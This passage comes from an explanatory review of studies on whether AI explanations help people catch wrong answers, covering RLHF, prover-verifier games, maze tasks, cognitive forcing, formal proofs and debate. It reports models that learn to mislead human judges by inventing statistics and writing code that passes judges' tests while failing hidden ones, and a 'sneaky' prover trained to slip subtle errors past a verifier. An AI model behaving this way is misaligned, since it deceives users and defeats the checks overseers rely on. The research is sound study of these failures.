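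In the first two experiments, GPT-4o moved people about as far towards a theory as away from it. In the first, people rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them (4.11 and 3.84 on a five-point scale). This supports step 3 in a setting where people could question the AI and object. Part of the difference in ratings may be because people picked theories they already found partly credible, so the arguments for them matched what people were inclined to believe. Those arguments also gave people more information they hadn't heard before.

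Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of people when the model argued against a theory, but for only 7% when it argued for one. The researchers looked for this difference only after seeing the data, but they found it again in the fourth experiment. Good evidence may therefore be more likely to change someone's belief by a large amount, even if it doesn't change beliefs more on average.

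Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its persuasive effect in favour of the theories by roughly two thirds and left its effect against them about the same. The effect in favour fell partly because the model did not try to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it should have. In these cases it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it still had only 64% of the effect of the standard model without the instruction.

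This is good evidence that people respond to content. The same model made a similar number of claims, but fewer were false and people found it less convincing. The evidence isn't perfect, because the researchers could not randomize whether the model complied, and the instruction may also have made the model sound more cautious.

A model can also mislead with true facts. In the first two experiments, belief in the theories still rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate. A model can pick out suspicious details and leave out the context that explains them, and a reader who looked up each fact would find nothing wrong.

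The fourth experiment used leading models from four companies. Claude, Gemini and Grok all argued for the theories when told to, and the researchers' prompt explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Gemini's share of false claims was more than twice Claude's, but Claude shifted people's beliefs more, so making more things up doesn't necessarily make a model more convincing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.0 points.

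Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, after people learned that the model had misled them and saw it rebut its own false claims, their belief in the theory fell to about six points below its starting level. So the false claims did not leave people attached to the theory, but they had to be told which claims were false.

People who already trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. People seemed to require stronger evidence before speaking in public. After Claude and Grok argued for a theory, the share of people willing to share a post supporting it rose by only about nine percentage points, which could be due to chance. After models argued against a theory, that share fell by about 24 points.

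### How training on human approval rewards convincing mistakes

Costello and colleagues' models misled people because the researchers told them to. Most users don't ask a chatbot to mislead them, but the common practice of tuning models on human ratings can make false explanations more convincing without anyone intending it. The method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, works roughly as follows:

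1. People rate a model's replies, or choose the better of two, often without much time to check them.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings.
3. They adjust the first model, over many attempts, so that its replies score higher with the reward model.

None of these steps directly measures whether a reply is correct. When a model can answer a question, a correct reply will often score well, so training can improve its accuracy. But when a question is beyond its ability, every reply it can write is wrong, and it can raise its score only by writing wrong replies that people like better. Suppose raters approve 30% of its clumsy wrong replies and 60% of its polished ones. Training will make the polished ones more common, so raters will approve more wrong answers even though the model is no more accurate.

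Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small open models. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote Python programs. The researchers had people judge each model's outputs from before and after this kind of training.

For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on ordinary users' preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies. The other was trained on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, people had mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests, and this reward matched human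 verdicts almost as well as two people's verdicts matched each other.

The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. In the results table, "mistaken judgements" includes both accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one, and the last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

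| Task and reward | Change in approval | Mistaken judgements, before and after | Wrong-answer acceptance (F), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewarded by users' preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, rewarded by judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, rewarded by two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

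The models' accuracy barely improved, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. Each extra approval adds a mistaken judgement if the output is wrong and removes one if it is right. For the programs, approval and mistakes both rose by about 14 points, so if the share of correct programs stayed level, practically all the extra approval went to wrong ones. The same calculation for the second reading model suggests that people also became less likely to accept its right answers. They became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just readier to accept answers, which is a worse result than step 4 predicts.

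The judges don't seem to have been careless. They earned more for correct judgements, used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540). Before training, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers, for instance by defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more relevant.

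In one example, the trained model argued that redirecting funds towards open-access journals would increase publishers' funds. It supported this with a made-up passage of statistics about how much open access would add to national economies. A judge agreed because of the "statement and statistics". Even if the figures had been real, gains to a national economy wouldn't mean that publishers would have more money. The judge read the evidence and believed it, but didn't notice that it failed to support the conclusion, so neither skimming nor a false premise fully explains the mistake.

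The trained programming model made fewer of the common errors that people look for first, and its code was harder to follow, with fewer separate functions. People therefore relied more on their own tests, and the model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but it failed on cases that judges didn't try. It therefore looked better than the untrained model's program for the same problem, which passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the first test that a judge tried.

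The researchers also trained models by rewarding correct answers directly. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. A method that uses a model's internal activity to detect deliberately sabotaged code did little better than guessing on the trained models, so signs of built-in sabotage may not reveal misleading behaviour that arises by accident.

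The size of these effects may not carry over to current chatbots. The models had about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than the leading systems have. The passages were several thousand words long, so nobody could read one properly in three minutes, and people with more time might have caught many of the mistakes. The programming reward only imitated human approval. But the underlying problem can occur in a model of any size whenever developers reward approval and the people or programs giving it make predictable mistakes, and a more capable model may be better at finding those mistakes.

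### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

Developers could instead reward a model for explanations that a less capable judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with primary-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They called a solution "legible" if a reader could follow it well enough to spot any errors. A legible solution may not accurately describe how the model found the answer.

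They first trained a model only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Text that is hard to judge isn't necessarily persuasive, since a reader may reject a right solution that makes no sense to them. This result therefore need not conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that training for correctness misled people less.

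Kirchner and colleagues then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. Each new verifier trained on the sneaky solutions from earlier rounds, so it had to learn to catch the kind of mistakes that had fooled previous verifiers.

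Ideally, the helpful prover would always give a correct solution that the verifier accepted, and the verifier would reject every incorrect solution, even one written by a model trying to fool it. This is a much stricter test than judging an ordinary sample of wrong answers.

The training helped but did not reach that ideal. Verifiers from later rounds were harder to fool, and the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge. By the end, people could judge them as well as they could judge the original model's simpler solutions, and the prover was substantially more accurate than that model. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

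The researchers also tested a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether its solution was right or wrong. They counted this attack as successful once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, which happened against some of the early verifiers. Training on human approval has the same problem, except that the judge is a human instead of a small model. Larger verifiers were harder to exploit, but one as large as the prover did not become more robust over successive rounds. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself.

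The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler during training. Its early wrong solutions often contained several obvious errors, but later ones could be correct except for one step, such as turning a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. People also seemed to find the later mistakes harder to catch, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The same training that makes an honest model easier to check therefore also produces a second model that is better at hiding mistakes, which developers would need to keep out of use.

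The method also depends on problems with known answers, because the training has to reward correct solutions in one role and incorrect ones in the other. Maths problems suit this well, but many questions that people ask chatbots have no answer key. The loss of accuracy may be easier to avoid. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the text in which the model works out an answer from the proof it gives readers to check. The model could then reason in whatever way worked best.

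## When people can check an explanation, and when they do

Training a model to write checkable solutions helps only if readers can and do check them. Both conditions bear on step 1 of the argument against relying on explanations, which is that the person can't easily settle the question without the AI. An explanation can get around this by giving the person a quick way to settle the question themselves. The verifiability of an explanation is how easily a reader can test it against something other than the AI's own claims.

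### A path through a maze

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Their clearest example is a maze. The AI's answer is that there is a way through, and its explanation is a drawing of the path. Finding a path through a large maze can mean exploring dozens of dead ends, but anyone can trace the AI's path with a finger and see whether it goes through a wall.

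They compare the path to a certificate, the computer science term for extra information that makes the answer to a hard problem quick to check. Suppose someone wants to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking one only requires looking at each link once.

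Most chatbot explanations don't make an answer easier to check. To choose between ChatGPT's two rankings of the baseball manager Joe Torre, a reader has to look up his record, just as they would have without the AI. If ChatGPT had quoted the record from a source the reader trusted, they could have settled the question in seconds.

The format of an explanation matters less than whether a reader can use it to check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld compare two cases in which an AI highlights part of a text. In one, the AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace, so reading that sentence settles the question. In the other, the AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects. The reviewer later calls the film terrible, but a reader would have to read the rest of the review to find that out.

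A path through a maze can be good evidence because a false one is hard to disguise. If only one exit can be reached, any path to a wrong exit must have a break in it. A reader who follows the whole path will find the break, so for that reader step 3 of the argument (that wrong answers come with explanations about as convincing as those for right ones) is false. Step 3 may still be true for someone who only glances at the maze, because they see a line leading to an exit either way.

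The path would be just as useful to the person checking it if the AI had guessed the exit and drawn the path afterwards.

Even an AI that is usually wrong can help people who can check its answers. In an example from Fok and Weld, two people sort pictures into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but they can always tell when it is right. They accept its right answers and otherwise decide for themselves. The person who is right 80% of the time alone would be right 82% of the time with the AI (10% + 90% × 80%), and the person who is right 50% of the time alone would reach 55%. If they couldn't check its answers, both would do better to ignore the AI.

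Even a maze path has limits as a check. If the path goes through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there may be another way through, so the person has to solve the maze from scratch. Comparisons are even harder to check. Suppose the AI says which of three exits is closest and draws a path to it. The path shows that the exit can be reached, but not that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to all three exits would help. But a person could not easily confirm that each path was the shortest possible, so they would still have to trust the AI for part of the answer.

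Some answers can't be verified when they are given. When an AI predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, an explanation can list relevant facts about the defendant, but it can't show what will happen.

Fok and Weld support their claim with a review of 29 tasks from published experiments. They judged that the explanations let people check the AI's answer in five of the tasks, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This also happened in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three it happened even when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

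The pattern is striking, but the experimenters had already published their results when Fok and Weld decided which explanations let people check the AI's answer. In two of the five successes, people could also interact with the AI, which may have helped for other reasons.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

People don't always check an answer just because they can. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) treat checking as a choice. A person can solve the problem alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. The first two options take effort, and the third risks a mistake. The researchers propose that people weigh these costs and benefits, often without being aware of it. A simple way to write the idea down is that checking pays when

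chance that the AI is wrong × gain from correcting it > effort of checking

On this account, an explanation makes people less likely to accept a wrong answer when it makes checking much easier. It does little if the problem is so easy that people would solve it anyway, or if checking the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem. The formula also implies that people have less reason to check a more accurate AI. If an AI is right 99% of the time instead of 80%, each check is one-twentieth as likely to find a mistake.

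Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments in which 731 online workers solved mazes. Each maze had four marked exits, only one of them reachable. An AI suggested an exit, and in most of the experiments it was right 80% of the time. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). Some people saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its path, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions ("left, up, right, up"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

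The table gives the estimated drop in acceptance of wrong answers for each comparison. The figures are in the units of the researchers' statistical model, not percentage points. A positive figure means people accepted fewer wrong answers in the condition named first.

| Comparison | Estimated drop | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path or answer only, easy mazes | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
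| Highlighted path or answer only, medium mazes | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path or answer only, hard mazes | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path or written directions, medium mazes | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted path or written directions, hard mazes | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent, hard mazes | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The highlighted path clearly helped in hard mazes, and it helped again when the researchers repeated the comparison in the experiment with bonuses. People with the highlights were also more accurate overall in hard mazes. Because the AI was usually right, they would have been less accurate if they had merely become more suspicious of every answer. This is good evidence against step 4, which says that explanations don't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

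The researchers also conclude that highlights make no difference in easy mazes, but the evidence for this is weaker because the interval is wide enough to include a benefit as large as the one in hard mazes.

Written directions contained the same information as the highlights, but people who saw them accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw only the exit the AI chose. To check the directions, a person has to follow each word on the maze without losing their place, which may be as much work as solving the maze. The directions didn't make wrong answers more convincing, whereas Kim and colleagues' paragraphs seemed to.

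In a small exploratory experiment, the researchers made the AI's mistakes even easier to see by turning the path blue after it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw these paths accepted a wrong answer. Each person saw only three wrong answers, so the true rate of accepting them could still be a few per cent.

The experiment used bonuses to test the effect of making checking more worthwhile. The AI gave a wrong answer for four of the 16 mazes. Someone who corrected all its mistakes would earn an average of 12.5 cents more per maze than someone who always followed it with the 50-cent bonus, but only a quarter of a cent more with the 1-cent bonus. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger.

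In the last experiment, people chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for a maze that also came with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlights in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. So people were willing to give up more credits for explanations that saved them more work.

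### From mazes to text

Mazes suit the theory unusually well. Vasconcelos and colleagues had less success with text in two earlier studies, which asked people questions about Wikipedia passages, with the evidence for the AI's answer highlighted in either one paragraph or five. The expected effects did not seem large, so the researchers stopped both studies early and did not report the numbers. They think even five paragraphs were too easy, because many people just skimmed for keywords. That may be right, but the theory still has much better support for mazes than for prose.

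Following the path also always revealed the AI's mistake. A language model's explanation for a wrong answer may contain no such visible flaw. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than the task takes to do, and added, "Maybe we need to build some."

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers on easy decisions, but not on hard ones. The explanations were feature-based, meaning they showed which parts of the input had influenced the AI's answer. People need to know something about the subject to judge whether those parts support the answer, so if a decision is too hard for them, they probably can't judge the explanation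 either.

The two results are consistent if a problem can be hard to solve while its explanation is easy to check. A larger maze is much harder to solve, but following a highlighted path through it takes only a little longer. With feature-based explanations, checking may require the same knowledge as solving, so both get harder together. Many questions people ask chatbots are probably more like this. For example, someone who doesn't know whether a drug is safe usually can't judge which facts about it matter.

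Even a partial explanation may help people check an AI's answer. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar with an AI's suggestions. Partial explanations reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions, though less than full ones did. Checking should be easy in this kind of task, since people who write a language can often recognise a correct sentence.

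### Making people think before they see the AI's answer

If people don't check on their own, a designer can try to make them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with a similar-tasting one low in carbohydrates. Each choice had about ten options. An AI made suggestions, and it was wrong about a quarter of the meals.

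One group had no AI. The groups with ordinary explanations saw the AI's suggestion and its reasons immediately, and some also saw a warning about how confident the AI was. The other groups used what the researchers call cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts quick decisions and encourages people to think. Some people had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer, some had to click a button to see the suggestion, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers analysed data from 199 people, each of whom used two of the designs.

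The table shows how people did at choosing the ingredient to remove.

| Kind of help | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong | Accepted the AI's wrong choice (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Ordinary explanations | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing lowered acceptance of wrong AI answers by 16 points (p = 0.003), but on the meals the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The result combines all three kinds of forcing (answering first, waiting, and clicking a button), which did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence here that answering first works better than the other two.

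The AI's mistakes should have been fairly easy to catch. It always missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. Someone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed that, for example, the rice was missing. But only 8% of choices were correct when people saw a wrong suggestion with an ordinary explanation, compared with 49% for the same meals without any AI. The experiment didn't test suggestions without explanations, so it can't show how much of this harm came from the explanation.

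People in the forcing groups were about as accurate overall as people with ordinary explanations. They did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that acceptance of right answers fell from about 72% to about 67%. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by more, so d′ would have risen from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that forcing people to think made them somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more cautious.

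Users may not welcome cognitive forcing. On a five-point scale, people rated the system as more complex with cognitive forcing (2.95) than with ordinary explanations (2.64). They also gave it slightly lower ratings for trust (3.72 versus 3.91) and for how much they would like to use it (3.62 versus 3.78), though both differences could be due to chance. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses the design its users prefer could therefore easily pick one that leads to more mistakes.

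Buçinca and colleagues also worried that cognitive forcing would mostly help people who enjoy thinking hard. The worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers (both the ingredient to remove and its replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy thinking hard and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the second rise could be due to chance. On choosing the ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

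### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations on two kinds of reasoning task. One was a visual puzzle, in which people work out the rules behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece. The other was the LSAT logic question that Bansal and colleagues had used. The participants were university students in science and technology, who earned 10 Israeli shekels for each correct answer and so had a good reason to check.

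In the first experiment, 27 students answered each visual puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heatmap showing which parts of the picture had most affected the AI's answer.

| When they answered | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
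| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy further. This rise in confidence was small but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.010). When the AI gave a wrong answer that contradicted a student's first answer, the student then gave the correct answer about a third of the time, both before and after seeing the explanation.

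In the second experiment, 100 students solved ten hard puzzles in five groups of 20. The AI was right on six of the ten. Students without the AI got 24.6% right, while the four groups with it averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%. The differences between those four groups could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gave no evidence that students did better with any kind of explanation than with the AI's answer alone.

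Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, which is how often students rejected a wrong answer from the AI and chose the right one instead. This measure is stricter than wrong-answer acceptance because switching to another wrong answer doesn't count as recovery. Students who read a paragraph of explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for students who instead saw the probability the AI gave to each option. The differences in recovery across the four groups with the AI narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

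We can't attribute the whole gap to the explanations. One group saw answers and explanations from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the other saw answers and probabilities from DCNet, a program trained on this type of puzzle. Claude's wrong answers may have been harder to recognise. With only 20 students in each group, a few good puzzle solvers could also have made a noticeable difference.

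The results for the LSAT questions were very different. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, answered ten questions, and ChatGPT-5 again got six of the ten right. All four groups saw answers from the same model. The expert explanations were the short ones that Bansal and colleagues had used.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Right-answer acceptance (H) | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
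| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the AI's own 60%, and their advantage in accuracy over every other group is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The evidence that they corrected more wrong answers is less certain, because the paper gives identical test results for correction and accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake.

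This is some of the strongest evidence against step 4. Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected 47.5% of its errors, so they accepted at most 52.5% of its wrong answers, and their d′ was at least 1.17. To match that, students who saw only the answers would have had to accept fewer than 20% of the wrong ones. That is possible, since they accepted only 62.5% of the right ones, but it is unlikely.

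A possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can compare each step of the explanation with the passage, and a bad step may point them towards the right option. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it also helps if the explanation is in the same medium as the question. To use a paragraph about a visual puzzle, a student has to translate the words back into shapes.

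But Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, and their explanations did not improve overall accuracy, so people's ability to check this kind of question can't fully explain the difference. ChatGPT-5's explanations may have been clearer or more detailed than the experts' one or two sentences. They may also have helped students understand the questions in English, since the researchers required good English but did not test it. Each group had only 20 students, so the study should be repeated with more students before anyone builds a system based on the result.

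Even in the best group, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors, although they could check the explanations and were paid for correct answers.

### Evidence one click away

Kim and colleagues found that links to sources helped people even though most never clicked one. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 online workers to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Workers could click to open two documents that the AI had used, both available on the same page. The AI was right about half of the claims.

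For each claim, people had up to five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The researchers had originally asked whether the claim was true or false, but in early trials people tended to read the evidence and ignore the AI. All participants saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

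One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The AI called this false, and its explanation quoted one of the documents, which said that a windmill on a good site could produce that much energy in three years or less. A reader could open the document and check that the quotation was there and said what the AI claimed.

The table shows how often people used the AI's verdict. The last two columns are calculated from these averages.

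| What people saw with the verdict | Right verdicts accepted (H) | Wrong verdicts accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

People in all three groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and the differences in acceptance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily lead to over-reliance when people have access to evidence.

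In this experiment, explaining the verdict raised acceptance of wrong verdicts by 4.0 points, about as much as explanations did in Palod and colleagues' experiment. An experiment of this size would usually fail to detect a true effect that small, so the result doesn't show that the evidence cancelled the usual effect of explanations.

People accepted far fewer wrong answers than in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The evidence probably helped, but people could also choose to do more research, which let them turn down a doubtful verdict without calling it wrong. Everyone had access to the evidence, so there is no comparison group to show how much difference it made.

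The clearest result is that 64% of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. People seem much more willing to check evidence when it is already on the page, as we would expect if they weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. But the researchers designed the task around judging the AI's verdicts, so people using a chatbot for their own purposes would probably check less often.

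Explanations also made people check less. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who read an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who read one about the uncertainty. Some people apparently felt that the explanation had told them enough. Checking less didn't measurably hurt their judgement here, perhaps because the explanations quoted the evidence and most people still opened some of it. It could matter more if the AI misquoted its sources.

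The evidence also has to be trustworthy, because opening a document lets a reader check whether the AI reported it correctly, but not whether the document is true. The researchers removed the names of the sources so that people's opinions of them wouldn't affect the results, and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Many participants still tried to work out where the documents came from. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source, although a false document can contain statistics too.

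### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal mathematical proofs are the extreme case of a verifiable explanation. An ordinary proof can be wrong and still very persuasive. But a mathematician or an AI can also write a proof in the formal language of a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. Checking such a proof is routine, even though finding it may be extremely hard.

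When a program checks such a proof, nobody has to find the argument convincing. The program checks every step the same way, however confident, elegant or long the argument is, so a wrong step can't get through because a reader trusted the AI, got tired or was in a hurry. People still have to trust the checker, but the part that decides whether a step is valid can be fairly small, and specialists can inspect it once and then use it for every proof.

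The checker can't verify that the formal statement matches what people meant. In Lean, for example, the natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone could therefore prove that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b. The proof would be valid, but anyone who took it as a fact about ordinary subtraction would be wrong. A mistaken definition can mislead even more. If it describes an object that can't exist, the checker will accept a proof of any claim about all such objects, because no counterexample exists.

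So people still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it. This is usually far less work than checking the whole proof, but it requires someone who knows both the formal language and the mathematics. A reader who lacks that knowledge and asks an AI to explain the statement in plain English is again relying on an explanation they may not be able to check.

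## Explanations that argue for and against the answer

Most explanations can't be turned into proofs that a program can check. But a reader who can't check an explanation may still be able to compare it with an argument for the opposite conclusion. Jurors who know nothing about a subject do this when each side calls an expert witness. An AI can offer a similar comparison by arguing both for and against its answer.

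### Three kinds of contrast

Researchers use "contrastive" for several designs. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that helps to tell them apart. Natalie, who is 62, retired and not very active, wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An AI recommends pilates, but many people would choose resistance training for her.

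- A "why this rather than that" explanation compares the AI's answer with one alternative. It might concede that resistance training builds more muscle, then argue that pilates is still better for Natalie because it does more for her flexibility.
- Arguments for and against one answer give reasons why pilates may suit Natalie and reasons why it may not. They don't have to name a better exercise.
- In a debate, one AI argues for pilates and another for resistance training, and each can reply to the other.

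A "why this rather than that" explanation mentions two answers but defends only the AI's, so it is still one-sided. The other two designs argue both sides. They are very similar when a question has only two possible answers, since any argument against one answer is an argument for the other. The main difference is that debaters can respond to each other.

### What a second argument can add

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives the central premise as the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A false claim conflicts with some fact, and an opponent can point to the conflict. Someone who reads only the defence of the claim may never learn of the conflict.

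Signal detection theory can show how much a second argument might help. Suppose that half of the answers are right, and that arguments for right answers are on average d′ standard deviations more convincing than arguments for wrong ones. One reader sees a single argument and accepts the answer if the argument is convincing enough. Another sees an argument for each of two rival answers and picks the more convincing. If the strengths of the two arguments vary independently, the best accuracy each can reach is:

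one argument: Φ(d′ / 2)

both arguments: Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ is the inverse of z, so it turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. With a d′ of 0.5, accuracy is 60% with one argument and 64% with both. With a d′ of 1, the figures are 69% and 76%. The gain from seeing both is larger if some topics are easier to argue persuasively for either side, because that advantage cancels out when the reader compares two arguments on the same topic.

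With a d′ of 0, accuracy is 50% either way. Two-sided explanations can therefore amplify an advantage that true arguments already have, but they can't create one. If step 3 of the argument against relying on explanations were exactly true, so that arguments for wrong answers were as convincing as arguments for right ones, adding the other side wouldn't help. Wrong answers could even have the advantage, for instance when the right answer depends on a technical point that readers can't follow and the wrong one sounds like common sense.

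### Hard science problems

Palod and colleagues tested this idea on 125 people, split into five groups of 25. The participants had finished high school and knew basic physics, chemistry and mathematics, but the problems came from a very competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. One group saw only the AI's answer. The other four also saw, respectively, a one-sided explanation, a two-sided explanation, DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace, and a summary of that trace. For the two-sided version, the researchers asked DeepSeek V3 for up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong.

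The last two columns of the table come from applying the formulas for discrimination and readiness to accept to the first two.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Answer and two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
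| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because only the group that read them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group. But their figures show the same pattern for summaries of the trace. People who read full traces accepted far more right answers than the answer-only group and about the same share of wrong ones, and their d′ was slightly higher than with two-sided explanations.

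The researchers' significance tests don't support the claim either. In a statistical model that accounts for differences between participants and between problems, people who read two-sided explanations were more accurate than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). But the two-sided group did not differ significantly in accuracy from people who read full traces (p = 0.933).

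The two significant results come from a set of 12 comparisons of accuracy and acceptance, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons. In a plain comparison of percentages, people with two-sided explanations were 7.3 points more accurate than people with the answer alone, but the 95% confidence interval includes zero, running from 2.6 points lower to 17.0 points higher. Each group made only about 100 judgements on wrong answers, so each d′ has a standard error of nearly 0.2, and even the largest gap in the table could be due to chance.

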